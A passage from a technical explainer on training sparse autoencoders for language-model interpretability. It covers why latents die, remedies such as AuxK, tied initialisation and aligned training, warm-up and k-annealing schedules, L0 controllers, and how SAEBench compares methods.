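A dead latent usually cannot recover on its own, because it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. Dead latents also reduce the autoencoder's usable width. If 70% of 32,000 latents are dead, at most 9,600 can match a feature. Gao and colleagues cite an autoencoder for Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

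### How latents die under each rule

With a ReLU, a latent is dead if its pre-activation is negative on every input. The ReLU's output and slope are then both zero, so neither the reconstruction error nor a sparsity penalty changes the latent's encoder row, encoder bias or decoder direction. Its pre-activation can still change only through the shared bias b, which the encoder subtracts from the input x and which still receives gradients through the live latents.

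Under TopK, a latent can also be dead despite having positive pre-activations, because k others always score higher. Latents 3 and 4 in the running example would be dead at k = 2 if A, B and C were the whole dataset. An outranked latent can become active again if the scores of the live latents fall, but a latent with only negative pre-activations can't.

BatchTopK would keep both of them alive, but it can also kill latents that TopK keeps. Suppose a sixth latent has a pre-activation of 1.0 on input B and negative ones on A and C. TopK selects it on B because 1.0 exceeds latent 2's 0.9, but BatchTopK doesn't because the smallest value it keeps in the batch is 1.2. BatchTopK requires a latent to have a large pre-activation on at least one input, while TopK only requires it to exceed the other latents on some input, even one where pre-activations are low.

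With p-annealing, the penalty turns latents off, rather than competition for a limited number of places. Late in training, when p is low, latents that are barely active are most at risk. If the penalty pushes a latent to zero on every input where it was active, the latent dies. The penalty's gradient then vanishes too, so lowering λ afterwards doesn't bring the latent back.

### AuxK step by step

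AuxK gives dead latents a task of their own, which is to predict what the live latents failed to reconstruct. In the recipe of Gao and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. The training code counts the tokens since each latent last activated, and flags the latent as dead when the count reaches 10 million. That is about 76 batches at their usual batch size of 131,072 tokens.
2. The autoencoder reconstructs the input as usual, which leaves a residual e = x − x̂.
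3. Among the flagged latents, the code picks the 512 with the largest pre-activations on that input.
4. The decoder multiplies these pre-activations by the latents' directions and adds them up to get ê, a prediction of the residual.
5. The error of this prediction enters the loss with a small weight:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) ‖e − ê‖²

Suppose k = 3 and latent 3 has a poor encoder row, so it scores only 0.5 on input A instead of 2.5. TopK selects latents 1, 2 and 4, and the residual contains 2.5 units along latent 3's direction. The auxiliary prediction supplies only 0.5 of those units, so the auxiliary loss raises latent 3's score. Once the score passes 2.0, latent 3 replaces latent 4 in the top three, and the main loss trains it from then on. When the score reaches 2.5, the squared error on input A has fallen from 6.29 to 4.04.

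The residual is a better target than the input because a dead latent trained to reconstruct the input could learn to copy a live one. AuxK resembles Anthropic's earlier ghost gradients method, which also trains dead latents through a separate reconstruction made only from them.

AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation needed for training, because the main forward pass has already computed all the pre-activations. Gao and colleagues found that results do not depend much on the weight given to the auxiliary loss or on the number of dead latents used, which they set to a power of two near half the model's dimension. The loss weight probably matters little because their optimiser, Adam, divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. A dead latent gets all its gradient from the auxiliary loss, so scaling that loss down by a factor of 32 barely slows the latent's updates.

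Both losses, however, train the bias b. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, a 2026 paper that uses nearly the same recipe, notes that the auxiliary gradients directly reach only the selected dead latents and b, but that changes in b can affect every latent's later scores. Giving the auxiliary loss a small weight limits this side effect.

Some versions also weaken the auxiliary loss when few latents are dead. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) multiplies it by the number of dead latents divided by the number that AuxK can use, capped at 1. If 100 latents are dead and AuxK can use 384, the loss has about a quarter of its usual weight.

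### Tied initialisation and resampling

Gao and colleagues also use tied initialisation, which starts each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction and then lets the two train separately. They don't say why this keeps latents alive, but it may be because of how the gradient affects active latents. When a latent activates, training raises its activation if its decoder direction points toward the residual and lowers it otherwise. Early on, the autoencoder reconstructs little, so the residual is close to x − b. If the encoder row and decoder direction are unrelated, the decoder direction is as likely to point away from the residual as toward it, so training lowers about half of all activations. If they are parallel, a latent activates only when its decoder direction points toward x − b, so training raises its activation.

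Resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, periodically gives each dead latent new weights that point toward directions the autoencoder reconstructs badly. AuxK also directs dead latents at the remaining error, but it adjusts their weights gradually instead of resetting them. Resampling has to be repeated because latents can die again between rounds. Gao and colleagues tried intervals of 12,500 and 25,000 steps for their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small.

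"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" tested its own two remedies on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents and k = 32, where up to 90% of latents died without any remedy. Most of the improvement came from AuxK and tied initialisation together. With either or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply at first and then generally fell for the rest of training. In the paper's largest run, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, 7% of latents (more than a million) were dead at the end, though the run stopped before the autoencoder had converged.

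The ReLU baselines had few dead latents without AuxK, but they used other remedies. The GPT-2 small baselines used resampling, and the GPT-4 baselines used a penalty that rose gradually over the first 5% of training.

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tested AuxK on the embeddings that a search system uses to represent texts. With 9,216 latents and k = 64, AuxK reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38. At k = 128, it reduced the average from 1,296 to 184. Each average covers three runs and has a wide error margin, so the difference between 38 and 184 may be due to chance, but the drop from 2,713 to 38 is far too large for that.

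### Live latents at different widths and values of k

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the ReLU with a learned ratio of two polynomials. It uses the autoencoders released with SAEBench as baselines and reports how many latents in each were alive. It counts a latent as alive if it activates at least once on about 4.1 million tokens of evaluation text. This test is stricter than the usual window of 10 million tokens. A latent that activates once per 10 million tokens on average has roughly a two-thirds chance of failing it.

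These are the percentages of live latents in the released TopK autoencoders. Pythia-160M has activations with 768 dimensions, and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304.

| k | Pythia, 4,096 latents | Pythia, 16,384 | Pythia, 65,536 | Gemma, 4,096 latents | Gemma, 16,384 | Gemma, 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.8 | 98.6 | 90.3 | 99.8 | 97.3 | 87.3 |
| 80 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 79.6 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 89.8 |
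| 160 | 99.5 | 94.6 | 66.1 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 90.4 |
| 320 | 66.3 | 46.3 | 25.5 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 86.6 |
| 640 | 23.3 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 70.8 |

Wider autoencoders have a smaller share of live latents at every k. As k increases, the share rises slightly and then falls in several columns, and on Pythia it drops sharply.

The small rise makes sense because a larger k gives each latent more chances to be selected. The effect was stronger in *Explanations that Transfer*, where the share of dead latents without AuxK fell from 29% at k = 64 to 14% at k = 128 and 4% at k = 256.

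The collapse is easier to understand from the number of live latents than from their share. At k = 640 on Pythia, the three autoencoders have about 950, 1,110 and 1,700 live latents, although the widest is sixteen times as wide as the narrowest, and their reconstruction errors are almost the same. In the narrowest, an average live latent is active on two thirds of all tokens, so the code is hardly sparse. With 640 active latents for 768 dimensions, an autoencoder can reconstruct nearly everything using much the same directions on every token, without the remaining latents.

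This fits the breakdown that Gao and colleagues saw at k = 512 on GPT-2 small, which also has 768 dimensions. They suggest that as k approaches the number of dimensions, learning the k directions that explain the most variance may compete with learning a sparse solution. At k = 512, widening the autoencoder also lowered the error much less than at smaller k.

The ratio of k to the number of dimensions probably matters more than k itself. The shares of live latents on Gemma at k = 640 (28% of the dimensions) are close to those on Pythia at k = 160 (21%). At the values of k that most researchers use, more than half of TopK latents are alive in all six columns.

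A large k doesn't make dead latents inevitable, though. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the narrowest Pythia autoencoder with k = 640, using their learned activation function and an AuxK-style loss. The share of live latents rose from 23% to 100% at about the same L0, but the error fell only from 0.15 to 0.13 in their units. At the two larger widths, the same fine-tuning revived almost no latents, possibly because these autoencoders already recover 99.9% of the language model's loss, which leaves little in the residual for dead latents to learn.

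### Dead latents in JumpReLU, BatchTopK and L1 autoencoders

The same tables show many more dead latents for JumpReLU than for TopK at low L0. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 20, 59% of JumpReLU latents were dead on Pythia and 28% on Gemma, compared with less than 3% for TopK on both. A JumpReLU latent gets no reconstruction gradient once its pre-activation stays below its threshold, and the original recipe in *Jumping Ahead* has no auxiliary loss to revive it.

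Careful tuning may be enough to prevent this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They followed the recipe used for SAEBench, but started the thresholds at 1.0, widened the window for the artificial gradient to 1.0 and gave the latents' weights an initial length of 0.5. Few latents died. They chose these values for their artificial data, so someone training on a language model would have to tune them again.

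BatchTopK did produce more dead latents on the same data at an L0 of 15, the lowest that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried, even with AuxK. These latents still activated occasionally, but far less often than once per window. They can't have been tracking rare features, because even the rarest feature in the data should appear about 500 times in a million samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the autoencoders had settled into poor local minima. AuxK can repeatedly revive such a latent, but it doesn't guarantee that the latent will learn to represent something useful.

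The problem was worse in Matryoshka autoencoders, a variant in which the first 128 latents, the first 512 and so on must each reconstruct the input without the rest. Ordinary AuxK trains every dead latent on the residual of the full autoencoder, but a dead latent among the first 128 has to help reduce the much larger residual that those 128 leave by themselves. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each group its own residual as a target, fewer latents died, especially at low L0.

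Standard L1 autoencoders had no dead-latent problem on this data, even without an auxiliary loss, as long as the penalty rose gradually from zero. This agrees with the ReLU baselines of Gao and colleagues. Results on language models are less consistent. About a quarter of the latents in SAEBench's ReLU autoencoders for Pythia were dead at a width of 4,096, regardless of L0.

### Aligned training

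Brzozowski and Chung also found about 20% of latents dead in standard ReLU autoencoders with 4,096 latents, compared with 27% with p-annealing. The p-annealing penalty's steeper slope near zero would explain a higher share of dead latents, but the two figures are rough and come from separate experiments.

Their remedy, aligned training, is the encoder constraint that they combined with p-annealing. It extends the idea behind tied initialisation to the whole of training, by building each encoder row eᵢ from the decoder direction dᵢ and a freely trained vector aᵢ:

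eᵢ = aᵢ + αᵢ dᵢ, where αᵢ = (1 − aᵢ·dᵢ) / ‖dᵢ‖²

With this αᵢ, eᵢ·dᵢ equals 1 at every step. For example, if dᵢ is (1, 0) and aᵢ is (−0.3, 0.5), then αᵢ is 1.3 and eᵢ is (1, 0.5). Training can change the second entry of eᵢ freely, but the first stays at 1.

The value 1 comes from the case of a single latent. If x − b = s dᵢ, the pre-activation before adding the encoder bias is s(eᵢ·dᵢ), which must equal s for perfect reconstruction.

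The constraint sends no gradient to dead latents, so it must work by preventing deaths. Without it, a sparsity penalty can turn a latent off by shrinking its encoder row or turning the row away from the decoder direction. The constraint prevents this by ensuring that the row always responds to the pattern that the latent adds to the reconstruction. In principle, a latent can still die if its encoder bias falls so low that it never activates.

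Aligned training left almost no dead latents on either Pythia-160M or Gemma 2 2B, even without p-annealing. It also sharply reduced their number in TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with 65,536 latents on Gemma. The benefit remained when Brzozowski and Chung trained on 500 million tokens instead of 50 million. Aligned training has no coefficient to tune and no flags to track.

They also tried keeping the encoder an exact copy of the decoder throughout training. This reduced the number of dead latents too, but reconstruction got worse. An exact copy lacks the part of the encoder row that is perpendicular to the decoder direction, and Bricken and colleagues found that part useful for telling similar inputs apart.

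More live latents are useful only if they represent something, and the evidence that they do is moderately encouraging. In autoencoders trained without the constraint, latents with a higher eᵢ·dᵢ tended to get better scores when a language model tried to explain them (correlation 0.32). They were also more likely to reappear in a second, larger autoencoder (correlation 0.65).

### Why AuxK fails on some models

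The same training recipe can leave almost no dead latents on one model and kill most of them on another. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical TopK autoencoders, with the same auxiliary losses, on GPT-2 and AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3. Within ESM3, another protein model, the share ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer.

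They traced the difference to the average of the activations. In some layers, a few dimensions have large values that hardly change from token to token. Let μ be the average activation vector. If b starts at zero, the pre-activation of latent i splits into two parts:

zᵢ = eᵢ·μ + eᵢ·(x − μ)

Only the second part varies with the input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension gets a constant +10 and activates on every input, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never activates. Which of these happens depends only on the random initial weights.

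Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem with γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random initial weights, they derive the share of latents whose pre-activation is negative on all of N inputs:

share always negative = Φ(−C/γ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 for N = 100,000. For TopK they add a term for competition:

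share never selected ≈ Φ(t − C/γ)

The number t is the point that a share k/M of a normal distribution exceeds, about 2.42 for k = 64 and 8,192 latents. The formulas then give:

| γ | Always negative | Never selected by TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 40 | 46% | 99% |

The last column includes the latents that are always negative. As γ grows, TopK selects the same k latents on every input, and the rest are dead before training starts. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and 98% of its latents were dead at initialisation. GPT-2 has a γ below 1. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the initial share of dead TopK latents and 0.82 with the initial share of latents that were always negative.

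Training revives many of these latents, but at very different speeds. On artificial data with γ = 20, latents that had positive pre-activations but were outranked came back within about 200,000 steps, as the live latents lowered their own activations. Latents that were always negative could come back only as b moved toward μ and cancelled the constant part. When Simon and colleagues froze b, these latents never came back.

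However, b approaches μ slowly. At γ = 5, it covered 99% of the distance within about 200,000 steps. At γ of 30 or more, it had covered only 50% to 70% after 2 million steps, and 75% to 90% of latents were still dead. When activations are large, a small change in an encoder or decoder weight has a large effect, so the live latents learn to reconstruct μ long before b does. Little error then remains to move b closer to μ.

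AuxK does not solve this, because the usual version passes pre-activations through a ReLU before predicting the residual, so a latent with a negative pre-activation contributes nothing and gets no gradient. AuxK did help indirectly at moderate γ. As the activations of live latents fall to make room for others, some latents drop below zero and die. AuxK gives outranked latents a gradient that helps keep them positive during this period. It did not noticeably speed up b.

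Removing the ReLU from the auxiliary path should give the negative latents a gradient. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) does this with a leaky rectifier, which leaves positive values unchanged and scales negative ones down instead of setting them to zero. Yin and colleagues use the pre-activations directly. Neither paper tests its version on activations with a γ as high as AlphaFold3's.

A simpler fix is to start b at the average activation, which makes the constant part zero from the beginning. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median, a kind of average that extreme values affect less. In a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none when b started at this average. The revived latents were also useful. With 2,048 latents, an autoencoder centred this way had latents matching 100 of 187 known biological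 concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents matched only 73.

Gao and colleagues already initialized b at the geometric median, so a large average can't explain why so many of their latents died without other remedies. Competition is the more likely cause, since only 32 of their 2 million latents could be active for each token. Competition also explains why AuxK worked so well for them, because AuxK can train latents that are merely outranked.

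Even with centring, 73% of latents on Evo1, a model of DNA, were dead at initialisation and about 58% were dead after training. Evo1's activations vary almost entirely along four directions, since 4 of their 4,096 principal components contain 99% of the variance. Only latents aligned with those directions can reach the top k. Whitening the activations, which rescales them so that every principal component has the same variance, eliminated the dead latents.

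Latents that start out alive can still die during training. Simon and colleagues found that high learning rates and strong sparsity penalties kill them, which is one reason to raise both gradually.

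## Warm-up schedules for the learning rate, the penalty and k

Three schedules aim to keep latents alive while the autoencoder is still learning which patterns to detect. All three act early in training and are easy to confuse, but each changes a different quantity:

| Schedule | What changes | Typical length | Failure it is meant to prevent | Used with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate warm-up | The size of each weight update rises from near zero | 1,000 steps | Large early updates push latents out of use | Any autoencoder |
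| Sparsity warm-up | The penalty coefficient λ rises from zero | 2,000 steps to the whole run | The penalty turns latents off before they have learned anything useful | L1, p-annealing, JumpReLU |
| k-annealing | k falls to its final value | 1% to 10% of the run | Latents outside the top k get no gradient | TopK, BatchTopK |

Sparsity warm-up is separate from p-annealing, which changes the shape of the penalty. The p-annealing code in dictionary_learning, an open-source training library, uses both. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) used a copy of the library in which the learning rate warms up over 1,000 steps, the penalty warms up over 2,000, and p starts to fall at step 15,000.

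There is little evidence that any of the three schedules helps. Most recipes list a schedule, with or without a claim that it helped, but don't include results for the same training run without it.

### Learning-rate warm-up

The case for warming up the learning rate rests on how Adam scales its first updates. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. At the first step there is only one gradient to average, so the ratio is 1 or −1, and every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the full learning rate, however small the gradient is.

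Suppose a latent's encoder row has length 1, and the activation vectors have 768 dimensions and a length of √768. The latent's pre-activations then start at a typical size of 1. At a learning rate of 0.001, the default for standard autoencoders in dictionary_learning, the first step can change the pre-activation on an input by about 0.6 if the changes to all 768 weights push it the same way. The same step changes the pre-activation on an unrelated input by only about 0.03. The main danger is therefore a pattern that all inputs share, such as a large average activation, because a step against it lowers the latent's pre-activation on every input.

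A latent that falls below zero, or out of the top k, on every input gets no gradient, so later steps can't correct an update that moved it too far, as they would in most networks. Adam even keeps moving it the wrong way after the gradient stops, because its updates follow a running average of past gradients. With the usual decay factor of 0.9, a latent that had a steady gradient moves by the equivalent of nine more full steps.

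With a linear warm-up over 1,000 steps, the first ten updates add up to about 0.055 of a full-size update, compared with ten full-size updates without warm-up. By the end of the warm-up, Adam also has a more reliable estimate of the typical size of each parameter's gradient, because it averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps.

The same problem returns after resampling, which gives dead latents new weights. The dictionary_learning code resets Adam's running averages for these latents to zero but doesn't reset the step counter, which Adam uses to correct for averages that start at zero. With Adam's default settings, the first update to a resampled latent is then about 3.2 times the learning rate, and later updates can exceed six times that rate if the gradient stays steady. The library repeats the learning-rate warm-up after each resampling, which keeps these updates small.

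The most direct evidence is an early post, *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, based on experiments with a one-layer language model. It ranks five parts of the training recipe. Lowering the learning rate and warming it up again, at the start and after resampling, is third, behind width and resampling and ahead of the learning rate itself and shuffling the data. The ranking is a guess, as the title suggests, and is weak evidence about recipes that don't resample.

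Google used a learning-rate warm-up of 1,000 steps, according to Stevens, who also uses a warm-up. Gao and colleagues mostly used none, to keep their analysis simple, and a SAELens tutorial sets the warm-up to zero steps. A warm-up may be unnecessary when the learning rate is low. The April 2024 recipe of Conerly and colleagues has a default learning rate of 0.00005, at which the first step in the example could change a pre-activation by only 0.03 instead of 0.6.

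So 1,000 steps is a convention, though a cheap one, since it takes up only half a percent of a run of 200,000 steps.

### Sparsity warm-up

An L1 penalty at full strength can turn off a latent whose decoder direction is still mostly wrong. Suppose a feature has strength a, and the cosine similarity between its direction and the latent's decoder direction is c. If no other latent is active, the best activation is

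f = a × c − λ/2

and the latent stays active only if c is greater than λ/(2a). With a = 2 and λ = 1, c must exceed 0.25. A random direction in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.036 with the feature, so the penalty turns nearly every untrained latent off. At λ = 0.1, c only has to exceed 0.025. More latents then stay active long enough to turn toward the feature before λ reaches its final value.

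An early update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes the same failure, with the penalty "killing off features before they find a useful direction".

The April 2024 recipe from Conerly and colleagues raises λ linearly from zero over the first 5% of training. With their defaults, λ reaches its final value of 5 after 10,000 of 200,000 steps. The recipe uses neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because less than 1% of latents are dead at the end of training.

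However, warm-up was only one of several changes to the training method. Conerly and colleagues also started the encoder as a copy of the decoder, which may help prevent dead latents. They stopped fixing the length of the decoder directions and multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction, so shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate no longer lowers the penalty. They believe this was the most important change, but say they did not test every decision separately, so the low number of dead latents can't be credited to warm-up alone.

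In the SynthSAEBench experiments, λ rose over the first third of training, and the L1 autoencoders had no problem with dead latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the warm-up was necessary, but they give no figures for training without it.

The January 2025 recipe for JumpReLU from Conerly and colleagues extends the penalty's warm-up to the entire run. With the suggested final coefficient of 20, the coefficient is 5 after a quarter of training, 10 at the halfway point and 16 at 80%, when the learning rate starts to fall. The last fifth of the increase therefore comes while the weights are adapting more and more slowly. Like p-annealing, this schedule makes the final L0 hard to predict before training ends.

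The recipe also starts with far more active latents than it ends with. Before training, Conerly and colleagues set each latent's encoder bias so that about 10,000 latents are active on each input. With 131,072 latents, each one is active on about 7.6% of inputs. The number of active latents should fall as the penalty rises, much as it does under k-annealing.

Conerly and colleagues think this starting point is important for avoiding dead latents. They also found the small extra penalty on inactive latents "extremely helpful" for this, but they do not single out the longer warm-up.

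A weak early penalty can also be harmful, as Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found when they used p-annealing without adjusting λ. Their penalty had a different shape from the one in the 2025 recipe, so the finding may not apply there, but it is a reason not to assume that a longer warm-up is always better. The warm-ups described here range from 2,000 steps to the whole run, and none of the recipes includes a comparison of different lengths.

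### k-annealing

TopK and BatchTopK have no penalty to warm up, but they can start with a large k and lower it. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Llama Scope* for 256 TopK autoencoders trained on Llama-3.1-8B. Over the first 10% of training, they lowered k from 4,096, the dimension of the model's activations, to its final value.

They introduced the schedule because, with k fixed from the start, some latents did not activate until halfway through training. They compare it to L1 warm-up, which serves much the same purpose.

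In the running example, raising k from 2 to 4 gives latents 3 and 4 a gradient from all three inputs. But if the ranking stayed the same, they would lose that gradient as soon as k fell back to 2. Annealing k helps only if the latents specialise while k is larger, so that each one ranks among the top 2 on at least some inputs.

Annealing k can give low-ranked latents considerably more time to receive gradient. Suppose k falls linearly from 4,096 to 50 over the first 10% of training, and a latent never ranks higher than 1,000th on any input. It would get no gradient if k were fixed at 50, but with annealing it gets one during roughly the first 7.7% of the run, until k drops below 1,000.

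Starting this high is also risky. In the Pythia autoencoders that Yin and colleagues examined, a k close to the number of dimensions left most latents dead. K-annealing doesn't cause the same damage, perhaps because it passes through this range quickly. It is unclear how long the annealing can safely last.

He et al. report observing that annealing improves convergence and gives more even activation across latents, but they give no figures. They rarely had problems with dead latents, even without an auxiliary loss. Annealing may not be the main reason, since they also initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder and warmed up the learning rate over 10,000 steps.

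The k-annealing method also applies to BatchTopK, where lowering k reduces the total of n × k activations shared across the batch. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used dictionary_learning to train BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK autoencoders, annealing k over the first 1% of steps.

In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a more recent post from the developers of SynthSAEBench, the AI model Claude repeatedly proposed changes to a Matryoshka BatchTopK autoencoder, trained it on the benchmark's artificial data and built on whatever worked. Lowering k linearly during training was one of five changes that together raised the latents' F1 score for detecting the known features from 0.88 to 0.97.

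The post gives no separate figure for k-annealing, so its share of the gain is unknown. Its author suspects that the changes are partly tuned to this particular dataset, and attempts to confirm them on language models have been inconclusive. k-annealing is worth trying for BatchTopK, but this result is weak evidence that it helps on a language model.

### A 2026 configuration step by step

Ghosh and colleagues list all three schedules for their full runs of 500 million tokens. At 2,048 tokens per batch, a run takes about 244,000 steps:

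| Event | Step | Tokens seen | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate reaches its full value | 1,000 | 2.0 million | 0.4% |
| k reaches its final value | about 2,400 | 5.0 million | 1% |
| Sparsity penalty reaches its full value | 5,000 | 10.2 million | 2% |
| Learning rate starts to fall | about 195,000 | 400 million | 80% |
| Training ends | about 244,000 | 500 million | 100% |

The sparsity warm-up applies to the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, and k-annealing to the two kinds based on BatchTopK.

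These schedules are short by comparison. In this run, a sparsity warm-up over 5% of training would last about 12,200 steps, and the k-annealing used in *Llama Scope* would last about 24,400.

If k also starts at the activation dimension here (2,304 for Gemma 2 2B) and falls linearly to 80, it is still about 1,390 when the learning rate reaches its full value. Many latents can therefore still be active when the largest updates begin. This seems useful, because a large update that lowers a latent's score is then less likely to remove it from the selection.

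K-annealing also takes effect before AuxK can. If a latent counts as dead after 10 million tokens without activating, AuxK can't revive any until about step 4,900, some 2,400 steps after k reaches its final value. The two methods are therefore complementary, and Ghosh and colleagues use both.

For BatchTopK, the fixed threshold for inference also depends on k. The code starts tracking this threshold at step 1,000, when k is still falling toward its final value and the smallest surviving activations are therefore unusually low. The setting of 0.999 is probably the weight given to the previous estimate at each update. If so, the influence of each early batch halves about every 700 steps and is negligible long before training ends.

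A warm-up with a fixed number of steps may not finish in a shorter run. A run of 5 million tokens at the same batch size has only about 2,400 steps, so it would end before a 5,000-step sparsity warm-up was half complete. Setting the warm-up length as a percentage of training avoids this.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount and selection of data while keeping the other training settings fixed, so their experiments show that this configuration works, but not how much each schedule contributes.

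### Controllers that adjust the penalty toward a target L0

Even with a well-chosen warm-up, the final λ still has to be found. Conerly and colleagues reported in April 2024 that a λ of 5 gave an average L0 of 39 on a one-layer model and either 70 or 33 on a four-layer model, depending on which activations they used. They also saw cases where training twice as long with half as many latents changed the error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

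TopK and BatchTopK avoid this problem, which Bussmann and colleagues present as an advantage.

For L1 and JumpReLU autoencoders, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a controller, which works like a thermostat. It multiplies λ by a factor m, and after every batch it raises m if L0 is above the target and lowers it if L0 is below:

1. It updates a running average of L0, giving the newest batch a weight of 1%, so that random differences between batches have little effect.
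2. It checks whether this average is moving toward the target. If so, it sets a gain g to 0.01, and otherwise to 1.
3. It computes the size of the adjustment, Δ = 0.0003 × g × tanh(10 × |average L0 − target| / target).
4. It multiplies m by 1 + Δ if the average is above the target, or by 1 − Δ if it is below.

The tanh function never exceeds 1, so λ changes by at most 0.03% per step, however far L0 is from the target. The controller also keeps m between 0.01 and 100. With a target of 25, it behaves as follows:

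| Average L0 | Trend | Rise in λ if this lasts 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Steady or rising | 35% |
| 30 | Steady or rising | 34% |
| 26 | Steady or rising | 12% |
| 30 | Falling | 0.3% |

The gain matters in the last row because the autoencoder takes time to respond to a change in λ. If the controller kept raising λ at full speed while L0 was falling, L0 would overshoot the target and the controller would have to lower λ again. But the rule depends only on the direction of movement, so even a very slow drift toward the target cuts the adjustment to a hundredth.

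A controller can also work against sparsity warm-up. While λ is still low, L0 is usually far above the target, so the controller would raise λ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore switch the controller on only after warm-up for L1 autoencoders. For JumpReLU autoencoders, they skip warm-up and use the controller from the first step. Few JumpReLU latents died, so warm-up isn't always necessary, at least with well-tuned starting thresholds.

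dictionary_learning instead puts the target into the JumpReLU loss itself, with the squared penalty from *Jumping Ahead*. This penalty has zero slope exactly at the target, where activating one more latent would usually still reduce the reconstruction error. Training should therefore settle slightly above the target. If one more active latent per input would reduce the squared error by G, the balance is at

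L0 = target + G × target² / (2λ)

With λ = 1 and G = 0.001, L0 would settle at 20.2 for a target of 20 and at 83.2 for a target of 80. In practice, the gap between L0 and its target should grow more slowly, because G tends to fall as more latents become active. The controller removes this gap by adjusting λ until L0 reaches the target.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the controller to compare architectures at the same L0, and it worked well enough for their benchmark. They did not compare it with a constant λ that gives the same L0, so it is unclear whether adjusting the penalty during training changes which latents the autoencoder learns.

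## Comparisons on language models: reconstruction and interpretability

In most of the comparisons so far, researchers tested their own method on one or two models, with a training recipe they chose. SAEBench compares more methods. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven kinds and scored them on eight metrics. The seven kinds are the standard ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, p-annealing and Matryoshka BatchTopK, which keeps the BatchTopK selection but changes the training loss. Co-authors of five of these methods worked on the benchmark, so no method alone had the advantage of being tested by its own developers.

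### One recipe for seven methods

The autoencoders reconstruct activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They have roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and at each width Karvonen and colleagues targeted L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Every autoencoder trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same batch size, learning rate and warm-up. The main results, and those below unless noted, are for the widest autoencoders on Gemma.

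A shared recipe makes the comparison cleaner, but it doesn't suit every method equally well. JumpReLU was trained on only a quarter of the 2 billion tokens that SAELens suggests as a minimum for its original recipe. The wider autoencoders were also trained on no more data than the narrow ones, although they have many more weights.

The methods with a sparsity penalty often missed their L0 targets. Yin and colleagues re-evaluated the released ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders and grouped them by sparsity level. On Gemma, the widest ReLU autoencoders in the groups for L0 targets of 80 and 320 had 127 and 474 active latents. A fair comparison therefore has to use the measured L0 rather than the target.

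### What the eight metrics measure

Loss recovered is the only one of the eight metrics that measures reconstruction.

For automated interpretability, a language model (GPT-4o mini) reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description of it. A judge then gets this description and 14 new snippets, four from texts that activate the latent and ten chosen at random, and has to pick out the ones that activate it. The score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over 1,000 latents. A judge that never picked anything would be right on about 10 of the 14 snippets, or 71%, so the useful part of the scale runs only from about 71% to 100%.

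Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a product review is positive or a biography describes a nurse. For each task, the benchmark finds the k latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes and trains a simple classifier on them. The main results use k = 1, so a high score means that a single latent can identify the concept.

Feature absorption happens when a latent for a general concept stops activating on certain cases because a more specific latent has taken them over. For example, a latent for words that start with S might activate on 95% of them but miss an arbitrary 5%. SAEBench looks for this in the first letters of tokens. It trains a linear probe for each letter, treats the probe's direction as the true direction for that letter, and measures how much each active latent contributes along it. If the letter's main latents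 contribute less than the activation contains, the score for that token is

absorption = (contribution of other latents) / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents)

If the latent for S contributes 0.5 on the token "short" and a latent specific to "short" contributes 1.5, the absorption is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75. The final score averages absorption over tokens, and lower is better.

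RAVEL measures whether editing latents can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. The test copies selected latent activations from one entity to another, for instance from Tokyo to Paris. Ideally, the language model then places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. The score averages how often the target attribute changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same. A supervised method that learns its own directions for the task reaches 0.87.

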